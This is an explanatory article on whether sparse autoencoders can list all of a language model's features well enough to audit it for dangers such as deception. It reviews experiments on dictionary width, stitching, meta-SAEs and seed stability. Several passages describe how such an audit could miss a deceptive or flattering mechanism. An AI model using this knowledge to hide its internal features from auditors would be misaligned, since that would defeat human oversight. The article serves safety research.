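# Dictionary width, feature counts and the plan to audit AI models by listing their features

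## What would it take to audit a model by listing its features?

Enumerative safety is a proposal for showing that an AI model is safe by listing all of its features and checking each one. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this speaker is lying". If researchers found nothing dangerous on the list, they would conclude that the model will never behave in certain dangerous ways. The proposal comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand.

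The main tool for listing a model's features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the model's internal state. An SAE produces a dictionary of candidate features. Researchers set the number of entries, called the dictionary's width, before training, and SAEs of different widths produce different lists for the same model. How much this matters depends on what auditors need from the list.

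### How a model stores features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The vector that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

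Researchers first hoped that each neuron, meaning each single entry in a layer's activations, would stand for one property. Some neurons do. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. The field therefore looks for features in directions: fixed patterns across all the entries at once. A feature is present to the extent that the activation vector extends along its direction. Word vectors gave the classic example. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as it would if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. On this picture an activation vector **x** is a weighted sum of feature directions,

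$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{w}_1 + a_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + a_N\mathbf{w}_N$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength on the current token, which is zero for most features most of the time.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than $n$ features by using directions that overlap. This is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then rebuild them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of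 a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an example of how overlap between features causes errors, using three features in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Each feature's reading is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the inner products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which identify the right features but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method of reading could distinguish this case from one where nothing is active. Superposition therefore works well as long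 as few features are active together.

Language models seem to meet that condition. They have information about people who are only slightly famous, and Elhage and colleagues guessed that several of their own names appear in fewer than one token in a million. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition has been demonstrated directly only in toy networks, where the experimenters chose the features themselves. The evidence for trained language models is more circumstantial. Shi and colleagues point out that a large probing study of the Pythia models found neurons behaving as superposition predicts, but did not test whether the features outnumbered the neurons.

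In a network without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, and an auditor could list the features by listing the neurons. Superposition rules out this method, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is then "no longer easy to know how many features you have to enumerate".

### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. They expected the first to reduce performance a great deal. SAEs take the second approach, which leaves the model unchanged but requires estimating its feature directions. Elhage and colleagues warned that the scale of this estimation problem would be massive.

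An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a middle layer wider than its input and a limit on how much of that layer can be active at once. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, justifies this design on the grounds that a dataset may span a great many concepts, but any one sentence or image contains very few.

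The SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each of $m$ latents, which are the entries in the dictionary:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets many of these strengths to exactly zero and leaves none of them negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one fixed vector per latent, its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, in proportion to the latent's strength:

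$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{d}_m$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{z})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The residual is the difference $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term penalises activity among the latents. In the earliest SAEs for language models, $S$ was the sum of the latents' strengths. Penalising this sum also weakens latents that ought to be active, which harms the reconstruction. Later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their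 strength. Some designs also add a third term to the loss to revive dead latents, which never activate.

Three settings shape the result, and the researcher chooses all of them.

- The width, $m$, caps the number of distinct entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with widths from 768 to 98,304.
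- The sparsity, which the researcher sets through $\lambda$ or $k$, governs how many latents are active on one token. The average of that number is called L0. It lay between 35 and 44 in the GPT-2 dictionaries.
- The training data determines what the SAE has a chance to learn. The GPT-2 dictionaries saw 300 million tokens of web text, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million activations for one of their experiments. A concept that never comes up in the text gives the training process nothing to build a latent from.

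None of these settings is a fact about the model. Shi and colleagues stress that the width of a dictionary is a choice, separate from the unknown number of features. For the same reason, they call the dictionary's entries latents and keep "feature" for what the model represents. Researchers still have to show that a latent matches a feature. Cunningham and colleagues hoped that for every true feature direction in the model, the dictionary would contain an entry approximately equal to it. This condition doesn't require every entry to match a feature, so a dictionary could satisfy it and still contain thousands of other entries that match nothing in the model.

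A tidy-looking dictionary is not enough for an audit either. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which other researchers held an SAE's directions close to their random starting values. That SAE scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests.

### The argument for a complete list

The case for listing features starts from the need for safety claims that cover every possible input. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term goals, gives the example "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance over a set of test inputs. An average reveals little about the worst case or about situations unlike the test, and some inputs will always remain untested.

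Elhage and colleagues proposed checking a model's features instead of its inputs. The possible inputs are practically endless, but the model has a finite set of features and must use them to respond to any new input. A complete list of features would therefore provide what they called a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". Someone who had checked every unit could hope to show that certain mechanisms do not exist anywhere in the model, which would give them reason to believe that it will never "deliberately deceive".

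They gave a second reason, the problem of unknown unknowns. Researchers usually look for a concept inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect something named in advance. A probe cannot find a danger that nobody thought to name, and it can mislead even about named dangers. Olah describes image models in which one layer detects dog snouts, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a dog's head. A probe for dog heads will succeed on the earlier layer, although that layer may be better understood as having no dog-head feature yet. A list that starts from the model's own units should avoid both problems, if someone can produce one.

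The name "enumerative safety" goes back to the same 2022 paper's note on who contributed what, which credits Nelson Elhage with recognising the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei with articulating it further. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company where most of the paper's authors worked. Later that year the interpretability team at Conjecture, a London company then working on AI alignment, used the phrase in an overview of discussions among researchers and attributed the hope of achieving it to people at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues brought it into the literature on SAEs in 2023. They describe it as explaining a model through a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that it will not do dangerous things such as deceive. They call it an "ambitious dream" and credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues.

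Its proponents were just as cautious. Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and said there was a significant chance it would not work. He added that one might only care about *deliberate* failures, and that it was very unclear how to define "deliberate" formally. Enumerative safety was a research direction, so it would be unfair to treat it as a broken promise. It is useful here because it shows what a list of features would have to be like.

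### The premises

Neither text sets out the argument step by step. Written as premises, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Features are the units of the model's computation. Every activation breaks down into them, and whatever the model does, it does through them.
2. The auditors' list contains every feature.
3. No rival list, with different entries, describes the model equally well.
4. No entry on the list breaks down into smaller meaningful parts.
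5. The auditors can work out what each entry stands for and judge whether it is dangerous.
6. If they find nothing dangerous, the model will not carry out the behaviour in question on any input.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are that the list is complete, unique and atomic. Leask and colleagues call a set of units with all three properties canonical, and their experiments on two models suggest that no single SAE width produces a canonical set. The damage to an audit depends on which property is missing.

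Auditors can conclude that a model has no dangerous features only if their list is complete. If even one feature is missing, they can say only that no *listed* feature is dangerous, and the missing one may be the kind of unforeseen danger that they made the list to catch. A large residual means that the dictionary has left something out, but researchers usually average the residual over a lot of text, and a feature that occurs once in a million tokens barely changes the average. A dictionary also describes only the place in the model where the researcher collected activations, so an audit of the whole model would need a complete dictionary for every place where a dangerous feature might appear.

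If the list of features isn't unique, the verdict of an audit may depend on which dictionary the researcher happened to train, because auditors judge entries one at a time. Two dictionaries can describe the same activity differently and both be accurate, just as a point on a plane has different coordinates under different pairs of axes. Suppose one dictionary has an entry for "flattering users to win their trust", and another, equally accurate, spreads the same activity over "praise", "the user's feelings" and "persuasion". An auditor with the first dictionary would raise an alarm, while an auditor with the second might see three ordinary concepts and approve the model. The audit could still work without uniqueness if every good list led to the same verdict, but somebody would have to show that, and training a few more dictionaries would not be enough.

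Atomicity matters partly because combined features can make the list much longer. Leask and colleagues use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents cover these, with two active on each input. A wider SAE can instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent is then active at a time, which the sparsity penalty rewards, although the combined entries add no information. The difference is slight here, but five attributes of ten values each would take 50 entries if listed separately and 100,000 if listed as combinations. Combined entries also weaken the claim about untried inputs. A dictionary of combinations has entries for those that were common enough in its training text, so it may have none for a dangerous combination that first arises after the model's release.

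But the smaller the units, the less an auditor can learn about danger from each one. The concepts "supervisor", "absent" and "delete" are each harmless on their own. If the list is truly atomic, much of what an auditor fears will be combinations of entries, which checking entries one at a time will miss.

The first premise is that features take the form an SAE assumes, in which each feature is one direction with one strength. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in two-dimensional subspaces, though they note that researchers dispute the interpretation. Conjecture raised the possibility that a network might assign different features to vectors with similar directions and different lengths, so that someone who looked only at directions could wrongly conclude that a capable model was safe. In such cases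 an SAE still returns a dictionary without reporting an error, and its latents approximate the true structure in pieces.

Premise 5 also takes the checking itself for granted. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the text that activates it, or by having a language model read that text and write a description. Cunningham and colleagues scored such descriptions by how well they predicted the latent's activity on other text, with 1 as a perfect score. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the best score was 0.57, for a latent that responded to the number 5 and more weakly to personal names. The worst was −0.11, which is worse than useless, for the description "actions performed by a subject or object". GPT-4 wrote these descriptions in 2023, and current models are far more capable, but some of the difficulty may lie in the features rather than the describer. Elhage and colleagues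 avoided defining a feature as something that humans understand, because a model that predicts how proteins fold might discover a chemical structure that nobody has a concept for.

The number of features is another obstacle. Olah worried that there might be too many to understand, and hoped they would fall into families, so that a person could see how the list was organised without reading every entry. He expected that AI might have to do much of the work, but recognised that the auditors would then need a reason to trust the model that did the checking.

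Premise 6 would remain doubtful even if the list were perfect, as Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote. A model that understands the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it. It needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a fraudulent email, so an auditor should expect to find a deception feature in any capable model, and finding one proves very little. They suggested a subtler claim, that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of features together with the connections through which some of them influence others. Conjecture's overview describes a similar claim, that no feature of one kind takes part in a circuit that breaks a given rule.

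The auditors would then have to list the connections between features as well as the features themselves. A model with a million features has about 500 billion pairs of features, and longer chains would add more combinations. To rule out a dangerous circuit, the auditors would need to know which of those connections matter and what they do.

An audit also calls for a different kind of evidence. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some information about a property. Further up are the claims that a method has recovered the feature's actual direction, that a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour, and that editing the feature changes the behaviour through the mechanism the researcher intended. At the highest level, researchers can use an account based on features to correctly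 predict what the model will do in cases they didn't use to build the account. An audit's conclusion belongs at this level because it is a prediction about untried inputs, whereas a perfect dictionary would establish only that the directions are right. Evidence for a claim at one level may not support a claim at the next. For example, a reconstruction can preserve everything the model does on the test text without reproducing the computation that led to it.

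## Do dictionaries of different widths find the same features?

Before anyone compared widths systematically, researchers at Anthropic had noticed two ways that wide dictionaries differ from narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A wider dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported that a wide dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a narrower one did not represent.

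If wide dictionaries only split features that narrow ones already contain, auditors could choose a width based on how much detail they need. If wide dictionaries also contain features that narrow ones lack, then a narrow list is incomplete, and auditors can't tell from its entries what is missing. Leask and colleagues devised one experiment to distinguish these cases and another to test whether the entries of a wide dictionary break down into smaller parts.

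### Eight dictionaries for one layer

The eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries all reconstruct the same activations, those of the residual stream at layer 8. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer, and in this model it has 768 dimensions. The narrowest dictionary has one latent per dimension, and the widest has 128 per dimension. Leask and colleagues trained all eight on the same text with the same sparsity penalty.

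| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

The last column shows how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 100% means that it predicts as well as before, and 0% means that it does no better than when the average activation replaces the real one.

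Wider dictionaries are more accurate, but each doubling helps less. The first doubling cuts the error by 18% and the last by 6%. L0 barely changes from 3,072 latents upwards, so the wider dictionaries reconstruct more of each activation with about the same number of active latents. We can't tell from the table whether the improvement comes from latents for things the narrower dictionaries lack or from sharper versions of latents they already had.

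### Stitching one dictionary into another

An SAE's output is a sum over its latents, so a researcher can take a latent from one SAE, add it to another SAE for the same activations, and see whether the reconstruction improves. Leask and colleagues call this stitching, and they use it to turn a narrow SAE into a wide one.

1. For each latent in the wide SAE, they compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the narrow SAE, and keep the highest value. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular.
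2. If the highest value is below 0.7, they class the latent as novel. If it is above 0.7, they class it as a reconstruction latent, meaning that the narrow SAE already has something like it.
3. They add the novel latents to the narrow SAE one by one and measure the error.
4. They link each remaining latent to every latent in the narrow SAE that it resembles, again with 0.7 as the cut-off. Each linked group is then swapped as a whole, with the wide SAE's latents replacing the narrow SAE's.

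The 1,536-wide dictionary had 657 novel latents relative to the 768-wide one. Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same experiments, gives the effect of adding each of the 1,536 latents to the narrow SAE on its own. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the error and 29 raised it. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised it, because the narrow SAE already reconstructed the same information and adding the latent counted it twice. Adding all 657 novel latents together cut the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%, about half of the gap in error between the two dictionaries.

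One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the narrow, 768-wide dictionary respond to "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine similarity 0.35), to "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and to "protect" and "security" (0.30). None of these is a broader version of "make sure". Where the "make sure" latent is active, the narrow SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wide SAE's is only 0.29 higher. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

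Most single swaps raise the error slightly, but nearly all lower L0. The reconstruction latents in the wide SAE therefore mostly represent the same information with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four such transitions and found both kinds of latent at every stage.

Leask and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Added latents stopped helping at a lower similarity than in GPT-2, so they lowered the threshold to 0.4 and could again move smoothly from one dictionary to the other. Bussmann and Leask report similar results for a pair of dictionaries from Pythia-410M.

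The exact number of novel latents means little, as the need for a new threshold shows. Similarity varies continuously, as Shi and colleagues point out, so any cut-off separates some latents that are nearly alike. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. The threshold also doesn't cleanly identify redundant latents, because 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents lowered the error when added, although the narrow SAE supposedly had their information already. Some of these 281 may only have compensated for the penalty, which weakens the latents' activations.

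The conclusion that narrow dictionaries are incomplete depends much less on the threshold, because it rests on the measured fall in error, which occurred in 628 of 657 cases. It also doesn't matter much that stitching compares decoder directions and ignores when the latents are active. Leask and colleagues compared similarity in direction with similarity in activation and found that, for similarities above 0.5, one accounted for 87% of the variation in the other.

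Stitching provides little evidence about very wide dictionaries, however. The widest in the study had 98,304 latents, whereas Templeton and colleagues had trained one with 33.5 million. The novel latents found at each stage show that the narrower dictionary was incomplete, but some much wider dictionary might still be complete.

Bussmann and Leask also tried to combine the dictionaries. They started with the 768-wide dictionary and went through the wider ones in turn, adding every latent that had no close match so far. After some retraining, a combined dictionary of 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary one with 98,304. The comparison is hard to judge, though, because the combined dictionaries also had far more latents active at once. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. An ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty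 would also have more active latents and a lower error.

### Latents that break down into other latents

Feature splitting suggests a tree in which each narrow latent descends from one broad latent. Some latents fit this picture. For example, the 768-wide dictionary has a single latent for days of the week, and the 49,152-wide dictionary has one for each day. In a reply to a reader, Bussmann and Leask add that the single latent's direction is close to the average of the directions for the separate days. They also found latents that respond to several days, so even this example does not fit the tree exactly.

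Other latents in the wide dictionaries closely resembled *several* latents in a narrow one. This doesn't fit a tree, because each of these latents would need two or more parents. Leask and colleagues suspected composition, the merging of separate concepts into one latent, and built a tool to look for it.

The tool is a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rebuilds each latent's decoder direction from a few *meta-latents*. Leask and colleagues trained one on all 49,152 directions of their second-widest GPT-2 dictionary. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction.

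The meta-SAE decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. It decomposed the latent for rugby into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R, and the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

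The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. A wide dictionary's entry for Einstein is therefore approximately a sum of entries from a narrow dictionary.

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than chance would give. By a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions. But the nearly half of the variance that remains unexplained may matter. Many people were famous German-speaking scientists, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from the others could lie in the part that the meta-SAE fails to reconstruct. The Einstein latent would then be partly a combination of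 other features and partly something specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the breakdowns make sense. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of the latents and the meta-latents. Given the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent, it then had to pick that latent's description from a set of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers described latents chosen at random. Knowing that a latent relates to science would often be enough to pick "Einstein" over four unrelated topics. The score therefore supports the claim that the meta-latents are relevant to the latent, but gives little evidence about whether together they describe it fully.

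Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the meta-SAE analyzes only decoder weights, not the model in operation. It can show that the Einstein direction lies close to a sum of other directions, but not that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts, or that changing the "scientist" part would change what the model does. The meta-SAE also has a chosen width, and its 2,304 entries may themselves be divisible. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods do not identify canonical units, but they have good evidence that many latents in a wide dictionary are not atomic, and this evidence doesn't depend on knowing what the atoms are.

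### Why training produces combinations

Composition follows from the way researchers train SAEs, as the example of the three colours and three shapes shows. Suppose that each input has one colour and one shape, that the model has a separate direction for each of the six properties, and that these directions have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. The activation for a blue square is then

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}}$$

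The six-latent dictionary rebuilds this vector with "blue" and "square", each at strength 1, and the nine-latent one uses "blue square" alone. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths. Training usually holds every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise it could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The "blue square" direction is therefore the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions divided by its length, √2, and the latent needs a strength of √2 to rebuild the vector.

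| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a blue square | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | "blue square" at √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, and the one with nine latents has half the L0 and a 29% smaller penalty. Training will therefore favour the nine combinations whenever the dictionary has enough latents for them, even though the model in this example has only six features.

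The change can happen gradually. If an SAE has room for a seventh latent, it can keep the first six and add "blue square", leaving "blue" and "square" inactive on blue squares. With all nine inputs equally common, this lowers the average sum of strengths from 2 to 1.93. The average falls further when the combination is more common, so common combinations are likely to get their own latents first. A dictionary of intermediate width would then contain a mixture of simple properties and compounds that depends on the training text.

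The argument doesn't require perpendicular directions. If two latents are active with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, they add $a_1 + a_2$ to the penalty. A single latent that points along their sum does the same work at a cost of

$$\lVert a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 \rVert \le a_1 + a_2$$

The two sides are equal only if both directions are the same. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses this fact to show that, in a wide enough dictionary, the optimal solution has at most one latent active per activation vector. In a TopK SAE, representing two properties with one latent frees one of the k active latents to represent something else.

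Dorrell also explains why general concepts tend to disappear from wide dictionaries. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent would be active only when a "dog" latent was active too. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain such a pair unless the two latents have the same direction. The dictionary can avoid this by having a separate latent for each breed, which is feature splitting, or by keeping a "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors, which is absorption. Either way, the outcome depends on the training objective and the data, and it gives no reason to think the model itself lacks a general concept of dogs.

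The proof concerns an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and no limits on its encoder, so Dorrell checked it on a real SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among the 3,700 latents active often enough to test broke the rule. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words is seldom active on English text, but on French Wikipedia it was active every time a certain grammatical latent was. An auditor who used the dictionary on other text would therefore be relying on entries arranged to suit the training text.

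### Splitting without anything to split

Splitting can occur even when the data contain no combinations and no hierarchy. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from two clusters. Their centres lay on opposite sides of the origin, each 2 units from it, and each cluster's points were scattered evenly in all directions around its centre. An SAE with two latents, one pointing at each centre, would describe how the researchers made the data.

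Makelov and colleagues compared the best such SAE with one that had 1,000 latents. They built the larger SAE without training, using 1,000 random points from the same two clusters as the latents' directions and adjusting only the overall scale. This random dictionary had a lower total loss than the smaller SAE at every strength of the sparsity penalty they tried, up to about 7, beyond which the smaller SAE was hardly ever active. Since the random dictionary doesn't depend on any training sample, more data would not reverse the result. The SAEs they trained with many latents available also ended up using many of them.

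The scatter is probably the reason. The squared length of a point averages 104, with 100 coming from the scatter and 4 from the position of the centre. The two ideal latents can rebuild only what lies along the line through the centres, which is about 5% of the total, while a thousand random directions can rebuild some of the rest. This makes the example extreme, since real SAEs explain most of the variance in a model's activations. It still shows that a lower loss at a greater width is no evidence of more features, because the number of clusters was two throughout.

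Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small. They used a task in which a sentence mentions two people, repeats one of the names, and leaves the model to supply the other, as in "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to". The task depends partly on whether the missing name came first or second, a property with only two possible values. SAEs trained on activations from the task regularly split this property into ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with no evident theme. Latents from SAEs trained with different random starts and different training sets were more alike than chance would explain, so the split was not just an accident of one training run.

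Makelov and colleagues note that this is not necessarily a failure, because the best sparse description of the model's states might not include the two-valued property. Settling the question would require showing that the ten latents do different things inside the model. Shi and colleagues looked for a study that shows this and did not find one.

Researchers can change the training objective to discourage composition. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains an SAE alongside a small meta-SAE and penalises the SAE when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild the SAE's decoder directions. On GPT-2 Large, this lowered a correlation-based measure of blending between latents by 7.5%. It also made reconstruction slightly worse. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. The modest improvement suggests that the pressure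 towards composition is hard to remove while the sparsity penalty remains.

### Same width, different random start

Two SAEs can differ even if they have the same width. Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and can end at any of many solutions that small adjustments don't improve. If SAEs with different seeds differed as much as SAEs of different widths, the stitching results might have little to do with width.

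Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, trained with different seeds. In one, 94% of the latents had a decoder direction with a similarity above 0.7 to some direction in the other. By the same standard, only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-wide dictionary had a match in the 768-wide one. For these dictionaries, width makes a much larger difference than the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also described its GPT-2 training runs as robust to the seed.

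Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. When they trained nine SAEs, each with a different seed, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

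Some latents without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description of it scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE would have had no latent for this feature and no reason to suspect that one was missing.

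The largest study of seeds so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted, for each latent in one SAE, how many of the other 95 contained a close match. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or hardly any.

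| | Model and location | Type of SAE | Width | What counts as a match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, residual stream, layer 8 | ReLU with L1 penalty | 3,072 | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, residual stream, layer 7 | TopK | 16,384 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, output of the sixth feedforward network | TopK | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder similarity both at least 0.7, with the same partner | 42% |

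Much of the difference comes from the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared types on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same width and about the same L0. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With an L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable. With TopK, the figures were 52% and 9.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between GPT-2 dictionaries that had an L1 penalty, and they think the penalty and smaller widths explain why earlier studies reported more than 90% agreement. However, the L1 dictionaries explained less of the variance in the activations than the TopK ones, 83% compared with 89%.

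The number of active latents also matters. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 80 in TopK SAEs, the unstable share grew from 5.3% to 11.8%. The matching method seems to matter less. Paulo and Belrose found about the same share whether they paired latents one to one or matched each latent to its nearest neighbour. They also required the encoders to match, which is stricter than the other studies' rule and may explain some of the gap. Shorter training can't explain the gap, since Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and Leask and colleagues only 300 million. More training increases agreement, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

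The evidence on width is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they widened their dictionaries, and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three models at widths from 16,384 to 65,536 and found no single trend. In Pythia-160M, the unstable share of features rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 but fell from 14% to 5% at layer 4. At layer 4 of GPT-2 it fell from 22% to 9%. In Gemma 2 2B it stayed below 5% at every width, although the stable share shrank. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a wider dictionary will be more or less reproducible without training several and comparing them.

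### Unstable latents in a stable region

A latent that fails to reappear might be a meaningless by-product of training, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence for the second explanation. They found that the unstable latents in each SAE concentrate in a subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole space. This subspace is much the same from one seed to the next, but the SAEs divide it up differently.

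Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data that had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the first 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs did recover the plane itself fairly consistently. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable latents, though the researchers add that it may not explain all of those in real models.

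In GPT-2 the shared region is also far larger than a plane. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents occupy about 60% of the 768 dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. A region that large is not yet a usable unit of analysis, because auditors who knew that different seeds find the same region would still need to know what the model represents inside it.

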